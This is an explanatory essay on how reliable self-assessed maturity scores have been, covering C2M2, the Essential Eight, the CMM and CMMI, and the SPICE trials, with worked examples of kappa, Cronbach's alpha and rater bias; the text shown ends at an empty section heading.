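# Self-Assessed Maturity Scores: How Reliable They Have Been, and Whether AI Risk-Framework Scores Can Be Compared Across Organisations

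## What a maturity score is and what would make it reliable

A maturity model describes how well an organisation runs its processes, usually in four to six levels. At the lowest level people do the work haphazardly or not at all, while at the highest they do it thoroughly, follow written procedures and check that the procedures work. An organisation gets a maturity score by comparing its practices with these descriptions. Maturity models spread through software engineering in the 1990s, and versions now exist for cybersecurity, air traffic safety and medical devices. Companies have also begun to score themselves against AI risk frameworks, which are published sets of practices for managing the risks of AI. Very often organisations assess themselves, and customers, regulators or the public then compare their scores with those of other organisations.

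The US Department of Energy (2022) publishes a model with such descriptions for energy companies, the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2). It has 356 practices in ten areas, called domains, and four levels numbered 0 to 3. One practice is to keep an inventory of the company's computers and control equipment.

| Level | What the inventory has to be like |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none. |
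| 1 | Staff have listed the equipment that the business depends on, in any form. |
| 2 | The list also covers equipment that an attacker could exploit. It ranks the items and records details such as where each one is, who owns it and which firmware it runs. |
| 3 | The list covers everything, and staff update it regularly and whenever systems change. They also wipe data from equipment before they reuse it or throw it away. |

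A level also reflects how firmly the company has built the activity into its routines. Level 2 requires written procedures and enough money and people, and level 3 adds named responsibilities and some tracking of whether the work is effective. The Department accepts that talented staff can get excellent results at level 1 with nothing written down, but a level 1 company has no assurance that the results will be as good when different people do the work.

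The levels are cumulative. To reach level 2 in the domain that contains the inventory, a company must perform all 5 of the level 1 practices and all 18 of the level 2 practices. For each practice, its staff choose one of four answers: fully, largely, partially or not implemented. "Fully" and "largely" both count as performed. The pass mark therefore lies between "largely", which means complete but with room for improvement, and "partially", which means incomplete. Two honest engineers could judge the same practice differently, and if they differ on one of the 23 practices, they may report different levels for the whole domain.

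### Who gives the score, and what for

In a self-assessment the organisation scores itself, by questionnaire or through an internal team. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* page describes C2M2 self-assessments as voluntary and free, and the department designed them so that a company can finish one in a day. A facilitator takes staff through the practices until they agree on an answer to each. The department's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* recommends a neutral facilitator who draws out the quieter participants, which should reduce the influence of office politics. Still, the answers depend on what the participants know and are willing to say, and no outsider has to check them against the inventory itself.

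An appraisal is a structured rating by trained assessors, who may come from inside or outside the organisation. An independent audit is a rating by people who do not work for the organisation and who examine the evidence themselves. An in-house appraisal team can therefore be well trained without being independent. Many schemes let organisations choose whether to use outside assessors. The *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, does not require independent certification, although a regulator, a government policy or a contract may require an outside assessment.

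Every score also has a scope, meaning the part of the organisation and the systems or projects it covers. Under C2M2, the scope can be the entire enterprise, one line of business or a single system. A gas company that scores only its pipeline division and a rival that scores everything it owns can both truthfully report level 2.

Maturity scores have two main uses, which place very different demands on the scores. A firm can use its own score to decide what to improve next, or someone else can use several firms' scores to choose between them. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) noted that the US Navy and Air Force were already using assessment scores in the second way when they awarded software contracts, most prominently scores on the Capability Maturity Model.

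Suppose a firm always rates itself half a level too high. This hardly matters when it measures its improvement since last year, because the same error is in both scores and cancels out. When a buyer compares the firm with a competitor, the error cancels out only if the competitor exaggerates by the same amount. There is no general reason to expect that, and a firm competing for a contract has a motive to exaggerate that it lacks when it is only planning its own training budget. Choosing between firms therefore requires comparability, which means that the same score has the same meaning in different organisations, but tracking improvement within one firm does not.

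Random error, by contrast, damages both uses. Goldenson and colleagues point out that any score is only one of many that an organisation might have received if assessors had returned repeatedly. A supplier may lose a contract because of a random difference in scores, and a firm may spend heavily on a process that scored lowest only by chance.

### The scoring rule

A scoring rule is the formula that turns ratings of individual practices into one score. For example, suppose two hypothetical firms are each rated on five practices. Firm A gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and Firm B gets 3 on all five.

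| Scoring rule | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average (the fifth practice counts 40%, the others 15% each) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 |

Firm A is ahead under the simple average, slightly behind under the weighted one and far behind under the lowest-rating rule. These differences come entirely from the choice of rule, not from changed ratings or mistakes. A published score of "3.4" or "1" is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

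An average uses all the information, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which the levels' verbal descriptions don't justify. It also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which is often wrong in security because attackers can exploit the weakness. The Australian model is stricter. Its eight strategies include patching, backups and multi-factor authentication. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021), an organisation that leaves out a whole strategy and accepts the risk, without equivalent protection, gets Level Zero both for that strategy and overall.

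A lowest-rating rule is strict, but it lets one mistaken rating lower the overall score by a full level. Suppose an organisation truly meets Level Two on all eight strategies, and an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each one a level lower. If the errors are independent, the overall score will be too low 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). If the score were an average, one such error would lower it by an eighth of a level.

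Large organisations face the problem again when they combine their divisions' scores. The Department of Energy lists the lowest level, the simple average and the weighted average as options. It adds that sometimes the company should not compute a single figure, because the range across divisions would be more informative. That seems right, though ranges make it harder to rank organisations.

Even an identical rule does not make scores comparable if the levels mean different things. C2M2 defines its levels by how complete and well embedded an activity is, while the Australian model defines its levels by how skilled an attacker the organisation could hold off. The meaning of a level can also change within one model. In its November 2023 update, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) called on organisations to deal with critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. The change affected Levels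 One to Three, so an organisation could have dropped a level without doing anything differently.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a maturity score reliable may be making any of four separate claims: that the questionnaire's items correlate with one another, that independent raters agree, that one kind of rater does not score systematically higher than another, or that the score predicts something, such as an audit result or the number of failures. Goldenson and colleagues use "reliability" only for repeatability, meaning freedom from random error, and "validity" for whether an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. A scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable by their definition.

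**Internal consistency** is the extent to which the items of a questionnaire move together: firms that score high on one item tend to score high on the rest. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1. Goldenson and colleagues cite 0.9 as enough for practical decisions and 0.8 for research. They also report an alpha of 0.9 for an early maturity questionnaire from the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the Capability Maturity Model.

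Alpha is easy to compute because it needs only one set of answers per firm, which may be why researchers report it so often. But a high alpha is not evidence that the answers are accurate. If every firm in a sample raised every answer by one level, the variances would not change, and neither would alpha. And if some managers rate everything generously while others rate everything strictly, that alone will make the items correlate and raise alpha.

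**Interrater agreement** is how often independent assessors give the same rating to the same evidence. The obvious measure is the percentage of identical ratings, but this makes raters look more consistent than they are, because two people who tick "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

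An invented example shows how it works. A firm and an auditor each rate the same 100 practices as "met" or "not met".

| | Auditor: met | Auditor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: met | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Firm: not met | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 practices, or 80%. Now suppose that both had handed out their ratings at random, the firm saying "met" 85% of the time and the auditor 75%. Both would say "met" for 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of practices and both "not met" for 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75%, so chance alone would yield 67.5% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they actually covered:

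kappa = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.125 / 0.325 ≈ 0.38.

Goldenson and colleagues use a scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch that labels kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The labels are only a convention, but 80% raw agreement may be no better than "fair" once corrected for chance, so raw percentages can mislead.

Kappa depends on how common each rating is. If the firm and the auditor had agreed on 40 "met" and 40 "not met" and disagreed on the other 20, with each rating 10 of those "met", agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. Similarly, in two trial assessments for SPICE, an international project to standardise software process assessment, pairs of teams agreed on 77% and 78% of ratings, yet the kappas were 0.59 and 0.70. It is therefore best to see the full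 table of ratings, or at least both the percentage agreement and kappa.

**Systematic bias** is a tendency of one kind of rater to score higher or lower than another, rather than random scatter. In the invented table the firm counts 85 practices as met and the auditor 75, a gap of 10 points. Kappa does not reveal this gap. If the 20 disagreements had split 10 and 10, the totals would have been equal, but kappa would have been 0.375, practically the same as before. Bias shows up in the direction of the disagreements. In 15 of them only the firm counted the practice as met, and in 5 only the auditor did. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is decent evidence of bias in this firm's scores relative to the auditor's, provided that the practices are reasonably independent of each other. It is not evidence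 about firms in general, and it does not establish that the auditor is right, since auditors can be too harsh or can miss things that insiders know.

Correlation is even worse at revealing bias, and researchers who compare two sets of scores very often report it. Suppose five firms rate themselves 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and an auditor gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the auditor scores every firm one level lower. This happens because a correlation compares each score with the average of its own set, which removes any constant gap between the sets. The gap does not matter to a buyer who only wants the firms in the right order, but it matters to one who requires level 3, because four of the five firms pass on their own scores and only two on the auditor's.

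Under the International Health Regulations, states must report every year on their capacity to handle outbreaks and other health emergencies, and they may also volunteer for an external evaluation. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* matched the items of the two exercises and found correlations between 0.51 and 0.79, but the external scores were lower overall. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compared 1,445 pairs of self-assessed and external ratings from 93 states between 2016 and 2023, with both ratings in each pair from the same year. The self-assessed scores were again higher overall, and agreement was weakest for capacities near levels 3 and 4.

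The gap seems to have narrowed. In the 2022–2023 editions, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant average difference. That is encouraging, but the differences could be non-significant either because they are small or because there are too few pairs to detect them. The comparison also covers only states that agreed to outside evaluation, which may well have less to hide.

**Prediction** is what most users of a score ultimately care about. The weaker test is whether a self-assessed score predicts what an audit will find, and the stronger test is whether it predicts outcomes such as defects, delays or breaches. A score that predicts audit findings may not predict outcomes, because the audit may itself be measuring paperwork.

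A study that Goldenson and colleagues describe shows that high internal consistency is not a sign that a score will predict anything. El Emam and Madhavji measured four dimensions of maturity in 38 departments that run information systems. All four had respectable alphas, from 0.82 to 0.91. The researchers then checked whether maturity went with success in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a new system has to do. Only one dimension, how well a department documents its goals and aligns itself with them, had a statistically significant link to the quality of that service (a correlation of 0.58), and it had the lowest alpha. Project management had the highest alpha and a correlation of just 0.22. None of the four had a significant link to the quality of the resulting documents and models. With 38 departments, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, so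 the null results are weak evidence that no relationship exists.

Few maturity models seem to have been validated. Alshareef (2025), in *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models*, cites a review of 409 articles on maturity models from 1973 to 2017, of which only 12 (3%) dealt with validated models.

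## Software suppliers and the Capability Maturity Model

In the 1980s the US Air Force was buying more and more of its software from contractors and had trouble judging which of them could deliver. It turned to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded mostly by the Defense Department. The SEI's method grew into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and later into the broader Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which has since spread to other industries, including medical devices. By the early 2000s, American companies were using CMM levels to choose between foreign software suppliers they knew nothing else about, and a supplier without a high level could lose a lot of business.

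### The 1987 questionnaire

Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, proposed five levels.

| Level | Name | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | It has ill-defined procedures and may have serious cost and schedule problems. |
| 2 | Repeatable | It uses standard methods to estimate costs, set schedules and control changes. |
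| 3 | Defined | It has written engineering standards, code reviews, training and a group that looks after the process. |
| 4 | Managed | It measures the process and bases its decisions on the data. |
| 5 | Optimizing | It uses data on errors and costs to keep improving the process. |

A contractor's level depended on 85 yes/no questions, such as "Is a formal procedure used to make estimates of software size?" To reach level 2, a project needed a "yes" on at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of those that the SEI had marked with an asterisk. For level 3, the same percentages applied to the 65 level 2 and level 3 questions combined, so a project could answer "no" to up to 13 of them and still be at level 3 if it met the 90% threshold on the asterisked ones. Humphrey and his co-authors admitted in a footnote that they had set the percentages arbitrarily. The organisation's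 level was the average over the projects examined.

Contractors could easily prepare for the evaluation. The right answer was always "yes", and bidders were to receive the questions in advance, along with the grading rule and the evaluators' follow-up questions. Humphrey and colleagues chose this design because they hoped contractors would prepare by improving their work. But a firm could also write a formal procedure for estimating software size a week before the evaluators arrived and never use it. A former development manager at the defence contractor Westinghouse told the journalist Christopher Koch that "it was easy to cram for the test", and Koch concludes in *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004) that companies only had to be good at filling out forms.

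That criticism is a little unfair to the method as designed, in which a trained team was supposed to spend at least three days with each bidder and ask for documents and demonstrations to support the "yes" answers. But some users skipped this check. In *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*, Fusaro, El Emam and Smith mention surveys of whole national industries in which professionals rated their own organisations, although SEI guidance advised against using the questionnaire on its own.

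Bollinger and McGowan (1991) soon questioned the grades' statistical reliability in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, published in *IEEE Software*. They argued that the Defense Department's grading system was so flawed that it should be abandoned rather than repaired. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in the same issue, in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, that the critics had misunderstood how the method worked in practice. They pointed out that the SEI told evaluators not to base their recommendations on the maturity grade, and cited the questionnaire's alpha of 0.9.

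The alpha is not evidence of accuracy, so it doesn't answer the objection. The point about recommendations is better, but buyers did not act as the SEI had told its evaluators to. The Air Force later encouraged potential contractors to reach level 3, and by 2004 many government agencies required it. Bollinger and McGowan returned to the subject in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009) and still found 85 answers "astonishingly sparse" as grounds for a label that could shut a company out of federal contracts. They viewed CMMI much more favourably, and considered its practices necessary, though not sufficient, for really important software.

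### How an appraisal works

In 1991 the SEI replaced the questionnaire with the CMM itself, a detailed model of good practice, and began to authorise lead appraisers to check whether companies did what they said. The Westinghouse manager told his bosses that this was "a different ball game" and that nobody could fool a good lead appraiser.

The lead appraiser heads a team of company employees, usually three to seven of them. They pick a sample of projects meant to be representative, typically 10% to 30% of the total, and look for evidence that these projects follow the model. They also interview managers and developers in confidence. The work takes one to three weeks. The company pays for the appraisal, which cost about $100,000 in 2004, and may use a lead appraiser from its own staff. A CMM level was often something between a self-assessment and an independent audit, because most of the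 team, and sometimes all of it, worked for the company that wanted the rating.

The rule for the final score was stricter than in 1987. The model had 18 "key process areas", such as project planning and quality assurance, each with a few goals. The team marked each area as satisfied or not, and a company reached a level only if it satisfied every applicable area at that level and below.

*The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) analysed 676 such appraisals that lead appraisers had reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. The median appraisal covered four projects, which may be most of a small organisation's work but is a small sample of a large one's. If a fifth of a large firm's projects ignored the official process, four projects drawn at random would include none of them 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The projects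 were not drawn at random, because the company influenced which ones the team saw. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) lists unsuitable sample projects, deliberately vague answers and the coaching of staff among the things that distorted results.

Koch's interviews illustrate the pressures. One appraiser found that management had coached every developer he was due to interview, so he began naming his interviewees only minutes beforehand. He thought the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching. Another appraiser said she walked out when an executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?", but her colleague stayed and the company got its rating.

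The SEI's data do at least show that appraisers often withheld the level a company had hoped for. Sponsors could choose how far up the model the appraisal went, and presumably nearly all who paid to have level 5 practices examined hoped to reach level 5. Of the 78 organisations appraised up to level 5, 52 reached it and 26 did not. Of the 408 appraised up to level 3 or beyond, 288 reached at least level 3. These pass rates are fairly high, but we can't tell from them how much scores were inflated, because sensible companies wait until they are ready before paying for an appraisal.

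### Exaggerated and invented levels

Even an accurate appraisal covers only the projects and period that the team examined. Every software services company that Koch interviewed claimed its level applied to the whole company, although appraisers had looked at only 10% to 30% of its projects. He also found four companies that advertised "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the appraisal took place, who did it or how many projects it covered. An SEI official had told him that no company would make such a claim.

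The suppliers argued that if the sampled projects were at level 5, the others should be too, because from level 3 upwards a company must have one central process that all its projects use. This would be reasonable if the appraisers had established that the other projects really did use the process, but a small sample leaves that uncertain. The companies were also changing fast. Some Indian suppliers were hiring 50 to 60 developers a week, and others may have bought firms that nobody had appraised.

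Levels also never expired, so a company could claim level 5 indefinitely, however much it had changed since its assessment. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought that a rating more than two years old was probably wrong. He contrasts the lack of expiry with the ISO 9000 quality standard, which required companies to be reassessed every six months to keep their certificates.

Some suppliers made up their levels. In 2003 a Chicago company hired an offshore supplier that claimed to be at level 4 but had never been appraised. Buyers had little means of checking such claims, because the SEI received reports from its lead appraisers but would not disclose which companies they had appraised, and it did not police what companies said in their advertising. Few buyers tried to check anyway. The head of one Indian supplier said that fewer than 10% of his customers asked for proof.

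Koch's article is journalism, and much of it relies on people describing misconduct by unnamed others. It shows that exaggerated and false claims existed and that little prevented them, but it gives no way to estimate what share of levels was false. The SEI acknowledged only one recent case in which it had revoked an appraiser's licence for improperly awarding a level. A company that claims its genuine level 5 also covers its other divisions has not corrupted the appraisal. A buyer who can see the appraisal's scope can correct for that exaggeration, but not for a rating that the appraiser sold.

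### Tighter rules under CMMI

People inside the scheme had worried about ratings at the top levels for some time. In *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop*, Paulk and Chrissis (2002) report on a meeting of 48 people, most of them from organisations at level 4 or 5. One working group discussed a widespread perception, which it said might or might not be accurate, that ratings at these levels varied unacceptably. People did not agree on what levels 4 and 5 required, the compulsory training hardly covered them, and there was no comprehensive way to check the results. The group thought this encouraged "level-grabbing" and asked the SEI to introduce quality checks on appraisals, but it declined to recommend a fixed interval for reappraisals.

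CMMI, which the SEI planned would fully replace the CMM by the end of 2005, brought more training for appraisers and a review of every appraisal for irregularities. Appraisers also had to file a statement of which projects and parts of the organisation they had examined and who had taken part. The statement could have ended misleading company-wide claims, but companies did not have to show it to anyone.

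The CMMI Institute now runs the scheme and audits some of the appraisals. Under its *CMMI Quality* (2025) policy, it may select appraisals at random or in response to complaints. Auditors can observe the appraisal, usually by video, read the documents, interview participants and ask the lead appraiser for proof of travel, such as an airline ticket or hotel bill. The institute can reject an appraisal's result.

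The audits concentrate on levels 4 and 5, which require companies to manage their work statistically. The list of typical faults suggests that some appraisers have accepted weak statistics. Some approved performance goals that nobody could measure. Others accepted a simple table as a predictive model, or confused the limits a customer demands with the limits calculated from a process's past variation. These errors reflect a lack of competence as much as a lack of honesty, and audits can catch both. But the institute publishes its lessons without naming the organisations, so a buyer can't use them to check a particular supplier.

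### Internal consistency and inflated ratings

The most extensive statistical evidence on CMM ratings concerns their internal consistency. Jung and Goldenson first tested whether the process areas measured one thing or several, and found three groups that largely matched the levels: the level 2 areas (how single projects run), the level 3 areas (how the organisation standardises its work), and the level 4 and 5 areas together (how it uses measurements to manage its work). Alpha was above 0.9 in each group, which meets the usual threshold for ratings used in important decisions.

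Earlier studies had obtained similar figures from the 1987 questionnaire. Fusaro and colleagues used answers from two groups of about 40 software maintenance professionals, who had rated their own departments. Alpha was 0.84 for a version with 25 questions and 0.92 for one with 56, and the researchers estimated that the full 85 would give 0.94. The differences come mostly from length, because alpha rises as a questionnaire gets longer, even if the added questions are no better than the old ones. Jung and Goldenson cite a study of 45 projects in one large company that found a lower alpha of 0.70.

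None of this can rule out inflated ratings, even if only some firms benefit from them. Suppose that appraisers rate ten firms on five process areas. Five firms satisfy all five areas and the other five satisfy none. Each area then has a variance of 0.25, and the total score, which is always 5 or 0, has a variance of 6.25:

alpha = 5/4 × (1 − 1.25/6.25) = 1.

Now suppose that the appraisers give in to pressure and pass three of the five failing firms on everything. The variances fall to 0.16 and 4:

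alpha = 5/4 × (1 − 0.80/4) = 1.

Three firms in ten now have a rating they don't deserve, but alpha is still perfect. We should expect this kind of inflation under the CMM's scoring rule, because a firm that wants level 2 gains nothing unless it passes every level 2 area. An appraiser who is willing to help will pass them all, which makes the area scores correlate. This could explain some of the high alphas and some of the neat grouping by level. Jung and Goldenson state that they did not consider systematic error.

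People who rated their own departments produced about the same alpha as trained teams with documents and interviews. If the appraisals were accurate, the alphas could be this similar whether the self-ratings were also accurate or much too generous.

### Self-ratings and outside appraisals

A direct test would compare organisations' ratings of themselves with what outside appraisers then found. Almost no such comparisons seem to have been published for the CMM. This is surprising, because early appraisals routinely produced the data needed. Staff filled in the questionnaire at the start, and the appraisal team reached its own conclusions afterwards.

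The nearest thing to a comparison of self-reported and appraised levels is a footnote by Goldenson and colleagues. They surveyed 138 people in 56 organisations one to three years after an appraisal and asked for their organisation's current maturity level. The answers differed relatively little from the appraised levels. But the respondents already knew their official level, so the result mainly shows that they reported it honestly, not how they would have rated their organisation without an appraisal.

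An appraisal in California allows a comparison between an outside rating and the level the customer sought. The state's courts had hired Deloitte Consulting to build a case-management system, which ran to about six million lines of code. Serious quality problems came to light around the start of 2010 and delayed the project by about a year. The courts then commissioned an outside appraisal against CMMI. According to Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011), four appraisers spent five days on site in August 2011 and examined all but one of the process areas for levels 2 and 3. The report's introduction states that the appraisal "will result in an independent ML3 rating", meaning maturity level 3, but its final pages record that the project did not achieve that level.

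The project missed narrowly. Of 336 practices, the team found 255 fully implemented, 27 largely and 54 partially, and none wholly absent. As in C2M2, "fully" and "largely" both count, so the project passed on 84% of the practices. That would have met the main 80% requirement of 1987, although the questions were different then and the project might have failed on the asterisked ones. CMMI doesn't let a company offset weak areas with strong ones. The biggest weaknesses were in measurement. Managers had defined thresholds that should trigger corrective action, for instance when work fell behind schedule, but did not actively use them.

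The Judicial Council of California passed the appraisal on to state legislators in *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011). The one-page summary mentioned "gaps with the CMMI benchmarks", but only the full report stated that the project had failed to reach level 3.

This case is limited evidence about self-assessment. Deloitte had based the project's procedures on CMMI, but neither document records that Deloitte had rated the project at level 3, so the project missed a target rather than falling short of a self-assessed score. The case does show that outside appraisers were willing to deny a level that had seemed almost certain from the paperwork. The customer had commissioned the appraisal, which may have made it easier for the appraisers to refuse.

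### Maturity levels and software quality

The courts also commissioned a separate review of the software itself from K3 Solutions, which found a solid architecture and thorough testing and expected the system to perform as designed. So a project can fall short on process and still get a good report on its product, which raises the question of whether maturity levels predict quality at all.

Goldenson and colleagues found that people in organisations at higher maturity levels reported better results, including better staff morale. At level 3, 80% of respondents rated their ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Everyone at level 3 rated their product quality as good or excellent, while almost a quarter of those at level 1 rated theirs as only fair or poor. The link between maturity level and meeting budgets was not quite statistically significant, and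 customer satisfaction dipped at level 2 before recovering.

Both sides of this comparison are self-reported, and someone who has spent two years getting a company to level 3 will want to believe it was worth it. The result is more credible because the correlations were similar when the researchers used the appraised levels, and because developers gave much the same answers as the managers in charge of process improvement. Still, nobody counted defects or checked delivery dates, and developers at a level 3 company may also feel that things ought to be going well.

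Individual companies have published harder data, such as defect rates that fell as they reached higher maturity levels. But Goldenson and colleagues warn that companies whose efforts failed are unlikely to publish, and that immature ones rarely collect the data. The published cases therefore show that improvement is possible, but not how common it is.

Koch cites contrary evidence from a survey by Reasoning, a company that inspects software automatically. Across 89 applications, code from companies that claimed a CMM level had on average as many defects as code from companies that did not, and the level 5 companies had the highest defect rates. When Reasoning sent the code back for repair and tested it again, only the code from the CMM companies had improved.

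The defects in this survey were measured, but the suppliers reported their own levels, and Koch documents that some suppliers in this market made theirs up. False claims would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. Level 5 companies may also have taken on harder projects, and only a handful of the 89 applications may have come from them. The survey is therefore poor evidence that genuine appraisals are worthless, but better evidence against relying on a level that a supplier merely claims, which was all that most buyers had. The result after repair fits what the model is supposed to measure, since a company with an orderly process should be good at fixing faults once someone points them out.

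## How far trained assessors agree: the SPICE trials

A CMM appraisal team discusses the evidence until its members agree on each rating, so the finished appraisal does not show whether another assessor would have rated the company differently. A buyer comparing two suppliers needs to know this. In the SPICE trials of the 1990s, researchers measured how closely assessors agreed by having them examine the same work and write down their ratings before discussing them.

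SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) was an international project to write ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for software process assessment. Its members tested the drafts while they could still change them, which was unique among efforts to standardise software engineering. El Emam and Jung (2000) explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* that the members were responding partly to complaints that such standards rested on anecdote and expert opinion. In the second phase of the trials, from September 1996 to June 1998, the project collected data on 70 assessments around the world.

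### The rating scale

SPICE assessors look at processes such as software design or quality management. For each process, they rate practices or attributes that cover how well the organisation plans, checks and standardises the work. They choose from four ratings, much like those in C2M2 and CMMI appraisals. The wording of the ratings changed between the first draft and the revised one.

| Rating | First draft | Revised draft |
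|---|---|---|
| Not | The practice is absent or does nothing for its purpose. | There is no evidence of achievement. |
| Partially | The practice does little for its purpose. | There is some achievement. |
| Largely | The practice largely satisfies its purpose. | There is significant achievement. |
| Fully | The practice fully satisfies its purpose. | There is full achievement. |

Under the revised draft, a process reaches a level if it is rated at least "largely" on every attribute of that level and "fully" on every attribute of the levels below. A single rating can therefore decide whether a process is at level 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a process is rated "fully" on all five attributes of levels 1 to 3 except one at level 2, which is rated "largely". The process is at level 2, because level 3 requires "fully" on everything below it. An assessor who rated that one attribute "fully" would put the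 process at level 3, and one who rated it "partially" would put it at level 1.

### Insiders and outsiders at an aircraft maker

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith report on a 1996 assessment under the first draft at a British company of 5,000 employees that designs and builds complete aircraft. The assessors examined the work of 50 people who wrote software for test rigs, which engineers use to try out an aircraft's electronics before fitting them.

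One assessor from inside the company and one from outside rated each of 15 processes. Each pair interviewed a member of staff together, but took notes and made ratings separately before comparing them. The assessors examined three of the processes three times each, which made 21 cases. Three outsiders and five insiders shared the work. The insiders had taken a five-day course the week before, and none rated a project they had worked on.

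The published figures, added together, show that the pairs gave identical ratings to about 79% of 376 practices. Agreement varied widely between processes and was perfect on four, including quality management. To pass, a process needed a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above the researchers' minimum of 0.4 by a statistically significant margin. Nine processes passed and six failed.

| Failed process | Practices rated | Identical ratings | Kappa | Who rated lower |
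|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining systems and software | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | The insider |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | The outsider |
| Implementing the software design | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | Neither |
| Defining the process | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | The outsider |
| Peer reviews | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | Neither |
| Integrating and testing software | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | Only one disagreement |

The last row is hardly a failure, because the assessors differed on only one practice out of 18. They rated nearly all the others at the same level, and kappa is very imprecise when ratings vary so little. The disagreements on implementation and peer reviews are more worrying because they went in both directions, and the ratings for these processes depended a good deal on the assessor.

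In the other three processes, one assessor rated systematically lower than the other. On maintenance, the insider, a senior manager who was the company's chief systems designer, was much harsher than the outsider. On quality assurance and process definition, the insiders were more generous than the outsider, who was the same person both times. El Emam and his co-authors think the insider who rated quality assurance was biased in the company's favour, but that conclusion seems hasty. He defended his ratings by saying that he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned, and if he was right about them, his ratings may have been more accurate than the outsider's.

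The study is therefore only weak evidence that insiders are generous. Insiders gave higher ratings in two of the three lopsided cases, but both cases involved the same outsider, who may simply have been strict. In the third, the outsider gave higher ratings. The researchers also had no pairs of two insiders or two outsiders for comparison, and such pairs might show biases too. Being an insider also did not always make a difference, since insiders and outsiders gave identical ratings to all 54 practices for managing resources and schedules.

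### Merging the ratings

To find out which ratings the assessors were confusing, El Emam and colleagues merged some of them and recalculated kappa. If assessors mix up "fully" and "largely", for example, kappa should rise when the two count as the same rating. Kappa rose for eight processes under at least one merger. Five of them gained most from a two-point scale, which combined "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not". Kappa for implementing the software design rose from 0.33 to 0.68. Project planning gained most from merging the two middle ratings, "largely" and "partially", which raised its kappa from 0.79 to 0.89.

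Kappa for quality assurance fell from 0.28 to 0.19 on the two-point scale, and the assessors still disagreed on 28% of the practices. They evidently differed over whether many of these practices were good enough, which is more serious than differing over fine grades.

The two-point scale matters most to a buyer, because "largely" normally counts as a pass. On that scale the pairs agreed on about 91% of all the practices. When a level depends on many practices, though, even occasional disagreements can change it. At the aircraft maker the disagreements clustered in a few processes, so most ratings were unaffected and a few were very unreliable.

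All these figures come from one assessment of one company, with eight assessors. For 12 of the 15 processes, a single pair of raters rated a single case. The very low agreement on maintenance could mean that the draft standard described the process badly, or just reflect the chief designer's standards. The outsiders probably also had more experience of assessments, and the researchers could not be sure that a five-day course made up for the difference. Of the 15 processes, only software design and quality management passed both in this assessment and in an earlier trial.

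### A benchmark for kappa

El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, pooled the aircraft maker's results with those of three other trials, which gave 70 usable cases from 19 projects in seven European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the cases below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. The invented firm and auditor in the first section, with a kappa of 0.38, would be in the bottom quarter.

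El Emam proposed these quartiles as a benchmark, with a kappa below 0.45 labelled "poor" and one above 0.78 "excellent". The labels only describe how reliable an assessment was relative to others in the trials. If most assessments were too unreliable for awarding contracts, even an "excellent" one might be. El Emam acknowledges that he did not examine how reliability affects decisions based on the scores.

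He had to leave out five more cases. In four of them all the ratings were the same, so he could not calculate kappa, and leaving them out makes agreement look slightly worse than it was. The fifth was an extreme case of bias at the aircraft maker, presumably the chief designer's. Leaving it out barely changes the quartiles, but bias like that would matter to a supplier rated by such an assessor.

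Each kappa measures agreement between individual assessors, but most real assessments use teams. Only 3 of the 35 assessments in the first phase of the trials had a single assessor. El Emam assumes that a team's ratings are more repeatable than one person's. This is probably right, so the benchmark may understate how repeatable team assessments are.

### The revised standard

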